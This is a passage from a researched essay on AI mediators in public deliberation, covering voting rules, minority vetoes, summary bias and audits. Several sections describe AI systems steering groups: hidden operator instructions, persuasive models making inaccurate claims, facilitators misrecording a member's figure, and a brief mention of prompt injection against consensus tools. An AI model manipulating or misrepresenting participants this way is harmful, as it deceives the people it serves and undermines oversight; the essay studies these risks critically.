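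Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method to rank drafts because it keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose the machine wrote two versions of A, and the three residents who favour A split two to one between them. If only first choices counted, C's two votes would tie it for first place with the more popular version of A, although most residents prefer either version of A to C. When drafts are compared two at a time, each version of A still beats C by three to two. These comparisons can form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method then ranks the drafts using chains of victories, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory.

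However, rankings record that the traders put A last but not that they find it almost intolerable, so the rule would treat a mild dislike the same way. Rankings don't prevent every kind of dishonesty either. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that when three or more options can win, every ranking rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards people for lying about their order of preference. In the Habermas Machine, people first write opinions, and the software predicts their rankings from these. A trader who writes that he could never accept any closure, when he could accept weekend closures, may change the predicted order. Tessler and colleagues think some participants might learn such tricks through repeated use, and say the effects are hard to predict.

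It is less clear how often the choice of rule matters in practice. Bakker and colleagues tried several welfare functions on real groups and found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the strongest dissenter's agreement. One likely explanation is that a rule can only choose among the drafts it receives, and drafts that one model writes from the same few opinions may all strike a similar balance. The Habermas Machine avoids exact duplicates but does nothing else to make its drafts diverse. The result also comes from small groups recruited online, and in the main evaluation all members of a group were on the same side on about half the questions. It is therefore weak evidence that the choice of rule wouldn't matter in a bitter local dispute, where the candidates might include drafts as different as A and C.

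### A veto for minorities

In the example, majority comparison chose A because three people preferred it and two did not, regardless of how the two felt about it. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Schulze method is "inherently majoritarian" and therefore a poor tool for finding common ground. They also argue that minorities need a guarantee that holds in every discussion, whereas the Habermas Machine experiments gave minority views a fair amount of weight only on average.

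One proposal is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin developed in 1981. It lets a group that makes up a share *t* of the participants block a statement if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − *t* of the alternatives to that statement. A small group can therefore block only a statement that its members all consider worse than nearly everything else on offer.

The traders are 40% of the group, so to block a statement they must prefer more than 60% of the statements to it. Both traders prefer B and C to A, which is two-thirds of the list, so they can block A. The residents are 60% of the group and need more than 40%. They prefer A and B to C, so they can block C. No group can block B, so B is chosen. The rule reaches this compromise using only rankings, without comparing how strongly people feel. If the traders lied and ranked B last, they could no longer block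 A, and A, the statement they like least, would win.

Chooi and colleagues also imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and sees the neutral statements as interchangeable, the Schulze method picks the insult, because its protection against vote-splitting means the 99 similar statements count for no more than one would. Under the veto rule, any group larger than 1% of the participants could block the insult if all its members preferred the other 99 statements.

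But a group's power to block depends on the mixture of drafts. Suppose the machine wrote 100 drafts, of which 60 supported full closure, 20 weekend closure and 20 an open street. The traders would prefer only 40 of the drafts to one supporting full closure, which is too few for them to block it. Chooi and colleagues accept that the voters must find the source of the drafts acceptable. They suggest, among other things, having the model write each draft from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen participant. They also prove that halving the error takes roughly four times as many drafts and judgements from voters. It is not obvious that the Habermas Machine's 16 drafts are enough.

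In the researchers' tests, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups would have blocked. Language models simply asked to write a common-ground statement usually did well, but did noticeably worse when not fitted to the population. ChatGPT supplied all the preferences in these tests, so nobody has yet shown that real groups would be happier with the veto rule.

### Several statements instead of one

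A mediator can avoid some of these conflicts by writing more than one statement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) aims to produce a short list, or slate, of statements that represents the groups in a population in proportion to their size. The statements may contradict one another, so the traders' view can appear in a separate statement from the residents'.

Suppose a slate of five statements is meant to represent 100 people, with each statement representing 20 of them. The guarantee is that if any 20 or more people would all give some possible statement at least a certain rating, the slate must match at least one of them to a statement that person rates at least that highly. This covers every statement anyone could write, including ones no participant thought of.

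To build the slate, the procedure asks a language model for the statement that would best satisfy some group of 20 people, where a group's satisfaction is that of its least satisfied member. It then sets those 20 aside, repeats the step with the remaining 80, and continues until it has five statements.

The proof that this works assumes that the model can predict exactly how each person would rate any statement, and that it can find the best statement out of all possible ones. Fish and colleagues tested the first ability by asking 100 Americans for their views on abortion policy and their ratings of five sample statements. The model predicted each person's fifth rating from their written answers and their other four ratings. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time. Nobody can measure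 the second ability directly, because nobody knows what the best possible statement is.

The researchers then matched each person in a second sample of 100 to one of the finished slate's five statements, with 20 people per statement. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", a very good result on a divisive subject. But a slate that the same model wrote from a single prompt, with no guarantee of proportionality, scored 78. Most of the success therefore seems to come from the language model and from allowing five statements, with the proportional procedure adding a modest improvement.

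Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also titled *Generative Social Choice*, worked out what remains of the guarantee when the model errs. The original promise breaks down, but a revised procedure keeps a weaker one. If predictions can be wrong by up to β points, and the model can misjudge by up to δ points how much people will like what it writes, a group may end up 2β + δ points worse off than the original guarantee allowed. If the model's statements attract only a share γ of the support that the best ones would, a group must be 1/γ times as large to have a claim. For example, with β = 1, δ = 0 and γ = 0.8, the promise weakens by two points and protects groups of 25 instead of 20. (Errors about a statement's length can raise the number further.)

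Two points is the difference between a statement that captures someone's view "exceptionally" and one that captures it "very well". The real loss could be greater, because β is the largest error, whereas the 0.93 in the abortion study was an average. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee a smaller loss of points in the worst case, although theirs did much better in simulations.

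Fish and colleagues suggest a check that does not rely on the model. Participants would vote on the slate and on statements written by other participants, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if the votes revealed no large group that it failed to represent. Even then, the guarantee protects only groups of at least a certain size. The bus driver who knows about the low bridge is one respondent in 10,000, so the guarantee does not entitle the driver to a statement on the slate, however important the bridge is.

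### When predictions are worse for some people

An average error also doesn't show whose preferences the model predicts badly. Tessler and colleagues compare the preference model to a ballot paper. If some voters find the ballot confusing, the outcome may be unjust even if officials count every vote correctly. They cite research suggesting that language models are less accurate at predicting the preferences of people who most naturally write in languages other than English or in non-standard English. The model may also be less accurate for people who struggle to put their views into words.

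Suppose 1,000 residents are choosing between two statements, and 400 of them write in a dialect that the model reads poorly. Of these, 300 prefer the first statement and 100 the second. Of the other 600, 240 prefer the first and 360 the second. The first statement should win by 540 to 460. But the model mispredicts the preferences of 25% of the dialect writers and 5% of everyone else. It predicts 250 votes for the first statement from the dialect writers and 246 from the others, 496 in all, so the second statement wins.

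The model misread 13% of the residents overall. If it had misread 13% of each group, it would have predicted about 530 votes for the first statement, which would still have won. Random errors switch votes in both directions, but they switch more votes away from the side a group favours, which shrinks that side's lead within the group. An error rate of *e* multiplies the lead by 1 − 2*e*, so the dialect writers lose half their influence while everyone else loses 10%. The voting rule still counts each predicted vote once, but the prediction errors have already made some people's votes worth less. A better rule cannot fix this, because it would be applied to the same faulty predictions.

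Nobody has shown that the Habermas Machine has this fault. It performed about as well with a representative sample of the UK population as with its usual online participants, but Tessler and colleagues say that only targeted tests could confirm that it works equally well for particular groups. People over 65, for instance, were under-represented in its training sample. More computing power may not help much. The machine's small preference model, trained on participants' rankings, predicted such rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model did, so it matters a good deal whose rankings the model is trained on.

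The developers propose several remedies. The system could treat an uncertain prediction as a range of possibilities instead of one best guess, or ask a participant a clarifying question when it is unsure. It could also show participants its predictions and let them make corrections. This last remedy is the most reliable, but it depends on people having the time and confidence to correct the system, and the people whose views it predicts least accurately may have the least of both. A final vote by the participants, like the one the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders held, would catch a bad statement but could not bring back a better one that the simulated election had already eliminated.

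### How well summaries cover minority views

Most public bodies use AI for plain summaries, with no voting rule or predicted rankings. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the most thorough test of such summaries so far. The researchers put each of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and health insurance, to 300 Americans and collected 3,000 written opinions. Five language models produced 750 summaries of these opinions. New participants then wrote an opinion and rated how well a summary represented it, how informative and neutral the summary was, and how suitable it was for policymakers. They gave 4,500 sets of ratings in total.

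The researchers used these ratings to train a small model as a judge, since asking people to rate every summary would have taken too long. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), but the correlation for the best general-purpose language model was about 0.20. The researchers used the judge to compare summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since overtaken. Overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

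The study's detailed analysis found no meaningful tendency for models to favour the opinions they read first or last, although its introduction lists such an order bias among its findings. The researchers had two models summarise 500 and then 1,000 comments on each of two questions, and checked how well the summaries covered the opinion at each position. Coverage rose and fell along the list without any consistent trend.

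The researchers did find a gap for minorities. For each of two questions, they collected 1,000 new opinions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model was worse at representing the people who said yes. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs, where few people placed themselves in a minority, and was about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. For all ten questions, the researchers also used software to pick out unusual opinions. These scored about 0.036 lower than the others, while randomly chosen groups of the same size scored only 0.001 lower.

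The 0-to-1 scale covers eight points of the original ratings, so the largest gap is about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale that people used, and the typical gap is less than a third. These gaps are small, but an average can hide a few people whose views the summary left out completely. The average gap on the ten questions hardly varied between models, from 0.031 to 0.040, so if a council asked a second model to check the first, the second would probably leave out the same views.

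It is harder to say whether the gap is unfair. The judge may give lower scores to unusual opinions whatever the summary contains, and the comparison with random groups cannot rule this out. A summary that gives views space in proportion to their support will also describe a rare view more briefly. That might be fair if the summary is meant to show how opinion is divided, but a serious failing if the council wants to know what could go wrong with the closure.

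### What a neutral mediator has to value

A mediator that takes no side in a dispute still needs some values of its own, and accuracy is the least controversial. Its statement should follow from what people said and should not overstate their agreement. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone might present a consensus statement as unanimous, or use it to justify actions that the group never supported. When they secretly left some members' opinions out of the drafting, those members agreed with the result less than the others did, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality almost as highly. A councillor who judges a summary by how well it reads would therefore miss omissions that the excluded residents notice.

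A summary can reflect people's opinions accurately but misstate the facts. If most residents wrongly believe that a closure would ruin the shops, the mediator can write "Residents fear that the shops will lose trade", which is true, rather than "The closure will damage trade", which repeats their mistake. It can leave the facts to the briefing.

Equal standing is more contentious. It requires that the model read everyone equally well and that nobody's influence depend on fluency or dialect. It also conflicts with the views of Mill, who would have given the lawyer more votes than the labourer, and of any resident who believes that people born in the town should count for more. People who accept equal standing can still disagree about which rule it implies. One may think it means equal votes, and another that the traders deserve extra weight because they have more to lose. Fish and colleagues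 say that treating participants symmetrically does not by itself make a process democratic, and they want the designers of a voting rule to state and defend the guarantees it provides.

The participants could choose the rule themselves, as Camden's panel did when it set its own threshold for consensus. Someone would still have to supply an initial rule for making that choice. But people who agree on a rule before they see the drafts can't easily pick one to get the result they want, and the losers will find it harder to say that someone rigged it.

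The last value concerns what a majority may impose. Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslim residents want to buy land for a mosque. If the whole town votes on every building, the mosque will probably lose, because most voters think it teaches a false religion. An AI mediator could handle this consultation accurately, understand every resident equally well, and still produce a group statement against the mosque.

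No aggregation rule reliably prevents this. Majority comparison would favour the 80%. Under the veto rule, the Muslim residents could block a statement only if they preferred more than 90% of the drafts to it. That might stop an insult to their religion, but not a polite refusal if half the drafts were polite refusals. Like asylum seekers facing a prejudiced group, the Muslim residents need legal protection, in this case a right to worship. The organisers could respect that right by asking about parking and building height instead of whether the mosque should exist. If residents object to the religion anyway, the mediator can report the objection truthfully and add that the council cannot lawfully act on it.

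This commits the mediator to something that some participants reject, and they could fairly say that it isn't neutral towards them. Such limits are safer coming from published law than from the AI's own sense of justice, because residents can read the law, challenge it in court and campaign to change it. A mediator that quietly softened views it disliked would be following the elite guidance model while claiming to serve the participants.

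Masley also opposes making AI models themselves mirror majority opinion. He notes that more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, and is glad that the main models don't reflect this. A mediator can follow this principle and still report participants' opinions faithfully. When it summarises a discussion about a Davis statue, it should say how many participants admire him, but if one of them asks what the Confederacy fought for, it should give the historical answer, whatever the majority thinks.

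### Common ground or a map of disagreement

The choice between statements A, B and C is difficult partly because the mediator can publish only one. It could instead report that three people strongly favour full closure, two strongly oppose it, and all five rate weekend closure near the middle. This would leave the councillors, whom residents can vote out, to weigh the competing views. They would also learn that nobody is enthusiastic about the compromise, which they could not tell from statement B.

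Tessler and colleagues suggest that a list of what a group agrees and disagrees about can serve as the agenda for its next discussion, and that people may accept a decision they dislike if they can see that the process treated them fairly. But a group that has to act together needs a common text. The peacebuilders, for example, wanted demands to put to world leaders, and an account of their differences would have been of little use for that. Such an account is usually more useful to an official who has to choose between groups.

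Mapping involves value choices too. Boehmer and colleagues describe a group of ten people in which nine hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. They would give the majority nine-tenths of the space in a report, because one paragraph for each side would suggest an even split. In a 160-word report, the minority would get 16 words. This fairly represents how opinion divides, but a minority's reasons can take as many words to explain as the majority's, and 16 may not be enough to explain why a diverted double-decker bus would hit a bridge.

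A report could separate the two by stating the level of support for each view as a figure and giving each distinct reason as much space as it needs. The mediator would still have to decide when two reasons are distinct. It could easily file the bus driver's comment under "traffic concerns" with several hundred complaints about congestion, where the councillors would never see it.

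## How those who control a mediator can steer the outcome

A mediator may obscure the bus driver's warning by accident or because someone wanted it obscured, and anyone trying to prevent a repeat needs to know which. Suppose the group statement on the shopping street favours the traders. This is deliberate manipulation if the firm running the process told the mediator to favour them. It is commercial bias if the developer, who may never have heard of the street, trained the model to write the agreeable prose that customers like, and that prose plays down the residents' anger. The steering is unintended if the traders wrote clearer sentences, which were easier for the mediator to reuse.

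A resident who reads the statement cannot tell which of these happened. A careful manipulator would choose methods that look like accidents, because they are easy to deny. Whoever controls a mediator has many such methods, since they can influence the question, the choice of participants, the briefing material, the mediator's hidden instructions, the candidate statements, the preference model and the final report.

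### Before the discussion starts

Suppose the council wants to keep the street open and slow the traffic. If it asks residents "How should we slow the traffic?", proposals to close the street are off topic. Many facilitators, human and AI, follow a sensible rule against digressions, so they would politely steer residents back to speed limits whenever someone mentioned closure, and the transcript would look like good facilitation.

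An operator with no view about the street can also narrow the question. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 11 of the 18 models scored higher when summarising answers to yes-or-no questions than answers to open ones, probably because the answers fall into two clear positions. An operator who wants a tidy report therefore has a reason to ask "Should we close the street?", which may leave weekend closure out of the discussion.

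The choice of participants can be just as decisive. In the five-person example, full closure wins because there are three residents and only two traders. If a third trader replaces one of the residents, the result reverses. An operator could bring this about by holding the meeting on a Sunday, when the shops are shut and many families are busy, but might also choose Sunday because the hall was free.

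### Facts and hidden instructions

A briefing can mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, if business takings rose on eight of ten comparable streets after they closed to cars, a briefing could describe the other two in detail. When a briefing is printed, everyone reads the same pages and a critic can point out what is missing. A chatbot gives each participant a different briefing, and only the operator can see them all. Before each conversation, the operator can also give the chatbot instructions that participants never see.

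*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far of what such instructions can do. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. The researchers told the models which position to argue for, then compared participants' opinions with those of people who had no such conversation. In the average condition, opinions moved by 9.4 percentage points. People who talked with GPT-4o changed their views 41% more than people who read a 200-word message it had written, and over a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

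The researchers then looked for what made a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Training with ten times more computing power | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

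The easiest change, giving the model a different instruction, increased persuasion as much as any other. Picking the most persuasive replies takes more work, but it resembles the way the Habermas Machine picks a draft. The Habermas Machine aims for approval, while the persuasive system aimed to change minds. A developer could swap one aim for the other, and participants would see no difference on the screen. The developer wouldn't need to be a leading AI company. Picking replies raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

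More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When researchers instructed a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who began by disagreeing. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. However, the false claims don't seem to have been what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An auditor who only checked facts could therefore miss an operator who steered people by choosing which true facts to present.

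These effects vary by model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that telling models to rely on information made some more persuasive and others less. The effect can also be smaller when people have firm loyalties. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot built to favour Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

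Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would have long, fact-filled political conversations with an AI unless they were paid to. That is a good reason to expect smaller effects in everyday life, but it applies less to a citizens' assembly, whose members have agreed to spend hours on one subject. Members also hear from experts and one another, which should weaken the influence of any single source. This would limit a chatbot's influence less if it coached members privately before they met, and Tessler and colleagues warn that the rapport built in such coaching adds to the risk of manipulation.

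A mediator's hidden instructions can steer the outcome without mentioning persuasion. "Emphasise practical solutions" would favour slowing traffic over closing the street, even though it sounds harmless. Publishing the instructions would help only if readers could foresee how they would affect this particular argument.

### Winning 5–0 without a real opponent

An operator can also decide the result by choosing the candidate statements. In the five-person example, statement C, "keep it open but slow the traffic", loses to both full closure (A) and weekend closure (B) because the three residents rate it at 3 out of 10. If the operator replaces A and B with statement D, "review the street again in ten years", which all five people rate at 2, the three residents prefer C to the only alternative.

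| Statements on offer | Result |
|---|---|
| A and C | A wins 3–2 |
| B and C | B wins 3–2 |
| C and D | C wins 5–0 |

The operator has not changed anyone's vote or misread anyone's opinion. A fairer aggregation rule would not help, because everyone prefers C to D. The report can truthfully state that participants unanimously endorsed C, and a councillor would probably take this as stronger support than a 3–2 vote for closure.

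This trick is easy to expose if participants can do more than choose between the statements. If they rate C out of 10, the residents' low marks show that they merely dislike it less than D. If they can vote for "none of these", the three residents might reject both. On Polis, a resident could add "close the street" herself. The Habermas Machine's round of critiques offers some protection, since residents can write that they want a closure. But the software still writes the second set of drafts and selects which ones they see.

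Even if nobody intends it, all the Habermas Machine's drafts could be versions of C, because nothing in the system ensures variety. Tessler and colleagues suggest checking the drafts with the same text analysis used to measure how much weight group statements gave to minorities. An auditor could then see whether any draft had reflected the residents' view, provided the operator kept the losing drafts. The measure is imperfect because a good compromise may combine ideas in a way that resembles nobody's original opinion.

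Even when A, B and C are all on the list, the preference model can remove the closures before anyone votes. If it wrongly predicts that one of the three residents would put C first, C beats both A and B by three to two in the simulated election. A developer could cause such errors deliberately by adding a small bonus to the predicted score of any draft that favours traders. A training sample with too few people like the residents could cause them by accident.

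Participants, too, may try to distort the group statement. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) found that unprotected mediators are vulnerable to this but that defences greatly reduce the danger.

Whoever writes the final report can also steer the outcome, mostly by leaving things out. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that partisan bias in AI summaries of parliamentary debates came mainly from omitting speakers' contributions, and much less from misstating them. In the street example, omitting the list of statements on offer would be enough. The firm writing the report might do this without instruction from the council, because it hopes for another contract and knows which result the council would like.

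### Nine charities and $7,200

The persuasion experiments tested models that had orders to take a side. A facilitator may also move a group's decision when its instructions tell it to stay neutral. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, looked at this in two experiments at Google DeepMind, with 879 participants and $7,200 of real money to divide among nine charities. (About 3% of people managed to take part twice.)

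Participants worked in groups of three. Each group held three five-minute text discussions about splitting money among three charities, with a different set of charities each time, and members chose their own split before and after each discussion. The more a group agreed, the more its choices counted towards the final payout. In the first experiment, 204 people tried facilitators built on three different models, each given only a short instruction to help the group reach a consensus. In the second, 675 people had one discussion without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised, and one with an AI that watched for problems such as digressions or hasty agreement and asked questions. The researchers told both AIs not to suggest how to split the money.

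The facilitators did not significantly increase consensus. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 points with the summariser and 7.1 points with the questioner. The typical group ended in nearly complete agreement anyway, which left little room for improvement.

But the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of a group's budget with the questioner than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. The charity still received $838, slightly more than an equal share of the total.

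Parisi and colleagues think this happened partly because facilitators repeated the splits people had proposed, which made unusual proposals more prominent. In one discussion from the first experiment, a member wanted to give two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%. Another had given the animal charities 50% each but was willing to change. The facilitator summarised both views and asked whether everyone would be comfortable giving the animal charities 50% each and the orphans nothing. It also invited anyone to argue for giving the orphans a little, but nobody did, and the group accepted the more extreme split. Repetition explains why the money might move, but it explains a consistent loss for one charity only if the unusual proposals about that charity were usually low.

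Another facilitator in the first experiment opened the discussion by offering three ways to split the money, and one member just picked the second. Near the end, another member asked to give 20% to a rainforest charity. The facilitator recorded this as 40% and proposed giving 45% to humanitarian aid in Sudan, although the members' figures averaged about 52%. The discussion timed out four seconds later, before anyone could object. Members still set their own final splits, so the mistake may not have changed the payout, but it shows how a mediator can misdirect a group through carelessness.

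Participants generally preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts do not support that claim. The researchers measured inequality by how much the number of messages varied among a group's members. This figure was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with the summariser and 2.1 with the questioner, while the members' total fell from 15 messages to 14. Participants also did not feel more included at the time. Right after each discussion, they rated how heard they had felt, and the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either one. Their impression of greater inclusion seems to have come from comparing the discussions afterwards.

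Commercial bias can be unintentional. Developers often train and select models according to what people say they like, and a company that did this with facilitators could end up selling one that makes people feel included while it moves their decisions.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes this combination of popularity, little gain in consensus and quiet steering as a recurring pattern. But it cites only two studies as evidence, one by Parisi and colleagues and *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), so the pattern is far from established. The second study deliberately kept its AI facilitator from making recommendations, and it warns that a facilitator with more influence over the decision would bring new risks of bias and over-reliance.

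The charity result has other weaknesses. The steering analysis was exploratory, since the researchers had chosen the number of groups to detect changes in consensus, not in the money each charity received. Testing two facilitators across nine charities makes 18 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance even if neither facilitator had any effect. The reported results for the women's fund survive a correction for this (p < 0.001, against a corrected threshold of about 0.003). But people in the same group influence one another, so a test that counted each person separately would exaggerate the evidence. The experiment also had no human facilitators, who might steer just as much, and five-minute chats between strangers are a poor guide to deliberation in a town where people have to live with the decision. The experiment is decent evidence that a facilitator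 can steer a group without anyone intending it, but weak evidence of how much steering a council should expect.

### How many groups an auditor would need

A shift of 5.5 points is small enough to overlook and large enough to matter, since it would turn 54% support for closing the street into 48.5%. Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether a mediator causes such a shift. She would compare groups that use the mediator with groups that don't, and the number she needs depends mostly on how much groups differ anyway. If δ is the shift and σ the standard deviation of the groups' results, the number of groups in each arm is

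$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Using 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and using 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. Suppose the standard deviation is 15 points, so that about two-thirds of groups land within 15 points of the average. Then *n* = 2 × 7.84 × 225 / 30.25, or about 117. She would need 234 groups in all, or 702 people in groups of three.

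The number of groups she needs depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation, rising from 52 per arm at 10 points to 208 at 20 points. If she checked nine options at once, as in the charity experiment, and corrected for the extra chances of a false alarm, the original 117 would rise to about 195.

The charity experiment had 75 groups per condition for each charity, because every group considered all nine charities once and spent a third of its discussions under each condition. If the standard deviation was 15, the experiment had about a 61% chance of detecting a 5.5-point shift. A shift of that size would have produced a p-value of around 0.02, well above the reported value. So either the groups varied less than this calculation assumes, or the test treated members of the same group as independent.

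The auditor cannot detect steering of this size from a single assembly, because it produces only one result and nobody knows what the same people would have decided without the mediator. Splitting the assembly into tables helps only a little. If 200 members sat at 20 tables of ten, with the mediator at half the tables, and the tables varied as much as the groups above, the auditor could reliably detect only a shift of about 19 points or more. Even with the 1,000 residents at 100 tables that Tessler and colleagues imagine, she would miss a 5.5-point shift more than half the time. The council would also have to run half the tables without the mediator it had paid for.

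Testing the software beforehand on many simulated discussions would be far cheaper, but a mediator that passed might still steer real people. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* cites several studies in which groups of language models behaved differently from human groups.

### A mediator that argues for the missing side

If summarising a discussion can steer it, a mediator might do better to push against the group's leaning. Xia, Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Consensus or Diversity?* (2026). Their supportive AI summarised the discussion, looked for common ground and suggested compromises. Their balancing AI looked for a viewpoint, drawn from a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people, that the group had not considered. It showed the group a card describing someone who held that view and argued for that view with evidence.

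Groups of four students discussed two climate policies, one requiring insulation and similar home improvements and the other expanding offshore wind power. Each group used the supportive AI for one policy and the balancing AI for the other. With the supportive AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members opposed the policy at the start. With the balancing AI, most groups became more moderate, and students reported learning more from the discussion.

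This result is plausible, because a group that leans one way produces more arguments for that side, and a faithful summary repeats them. An operator could therefore steer the outcome by seating like-minded people together, even with a perfectly accurate mediator. But the experiment involved only 16 students, all from one master's course, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than conclusive. It also had only four groups, far fewer than the auditor would need.

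Balancing a discussion also steers it. In the Dutch experiment, a language model decided which viewpoint was missing, and the researchers chose the documents it could use as evidence. An operator who wanted to protect the traders could have the mediator argue against closure at every table that favoured it, and call this balance. If a group agrees because the evidence is good, a mediator that keeps finding objections makes a weak case look stronger than it is. Judging whether a mediator has balanced a discussion or distorted it requires some idea of where a fair discussion would have led.

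### Deliberative polls as a standard of fair influence

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) take this standard from deliberative polls. They argue that if talking to an AI changes opinions in much the same way as taking part in a poll, there is an initial case that its influence is fair. People who disagree about whether support for a tax should rise or fall might still accept this test, because it relies on a process both sides can regard as legitimate.

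The researchers used 65 proposals from four polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Scout. They did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model for about ten minutes. The rest talked to it about travel, to show whether simply using a chatbot changed their views.

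About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations, but there was no such link for conversations about travel. The six models had similar effects, even though participants found some much more accurate and enjoyable than others. This is encouraging about the models' ordinary behaviour, but a shared bias would be harder to notice if all the models pushed people in the same direction.

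The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, but hardly changed after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because chatbots tell people what they want to hear, whereas political opponents talking face to face do not, but they did not test this.

Influence that matches a deliberative poll is not always legitimate. Suppose residents would come to favour closing the street after a fair discussion, but a chatbot persuades them with an invented figure about shop takings. Their opinions would change just as they would have in a poll, so the chatbot would pass the test, but the residents could rightly complain that it had tricked them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar changes of opinion can come about in very different ways, and that the polls' briefings are not perfectly neutral.

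A mismatch doesn't prove manipulation either, because an AI might tell people something important that the poll's briefings left out or that nobody knew when the poll took place. Hewitt and colleagues therefore want someone to investigate large differences case by case, especially those that would benefit the company that made the model. Their own data would be a good place to look, since more than half the proposals come from Meta's 2023 forum on how chatbots should behave. Every developer has interests in that subject, and Meta also makes Llama.

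The benchmark is less useful against an operator who wants to steer one decision. A model could match the polls on 64 proposals and steer participants strongly on the last one without much effect on its overall benchmark result. The firm that runs the street consultation could also give the model hidden instructions after it has passed with its ordinary settings. Nobody has held a deliberative poll about this particular street, so there is nothing to compare the mediator's influence with. If the council had such a poll, it would already know most of what it wanted the mediator to find out.

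Hewitt and colleagues also advise developers not to train models to match the polls. Such a model would score well whether or not it gave people good reasons, so developers could no longer learn much from its score about how it influences people. It would also lead residents towards opinions that somebody had chosen in advance, on the theory that residents would have reached them anyway. This is a version of the elite guidance model in which a forecast of the public's considered judgement replaces the experts' opinion.

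## Who should control the mediator

No single council can hold enough discussions to detect a modest amount of steering, so residents depend heavily on whoever controls the mediator. Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built the Habermas Machine, ask in their 2026 paper who should be responsible for training and deploying such a system, but they do not answer the question.

### The developer

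The case for leaving control with the developer rests mostly on competence. If a mediator keeps classifying the bus driver's warning as a comment about congestion, the people who trained it are best placed to find out why. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the public should have much more power over AI, but grants that developers are closer to the information good decisions require and can act faster than regulators. A developer with clients in many towns also has little stake in whether any one town closes a street.

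The company that provides the mediator might run consultations on issues that affect its own interests, such as a new data centre or how strictly to regulate AI. It also wants the council to hire it again, which gives it a reason to produce reports that councils like. And it can change the product whenever it wishes. If it updates the model halfway through a consultation, one version will process the comments residents sent in March and another will process those sent in April.

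Bowling Green is a partial example, since Jigsaw approached the county and supplied the sorting tool, although local people handled the later stages. Developers keep some control even when a council runs everything itself. Tessler and colleagues point out that one could build a version of the Habermas Machine by giving instructions to an ordinary chatbot such as Gemini or Claude. The council would write those instructions, but the chatbot's developer would already have trained it to behave in some ways and avoid others.

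### The government that orders the process

A council has a better claim to control the mediator than a company does because voters can remove it. It also has to carry out its decisions, and in England a court can overrule it for ignoring consultation responses. The British government has gone furthest toward government control by building Consult itself. The OECD's *What can governments do?* describes the tool as part of a planned suite of open-source AI software for every level of British public administration.

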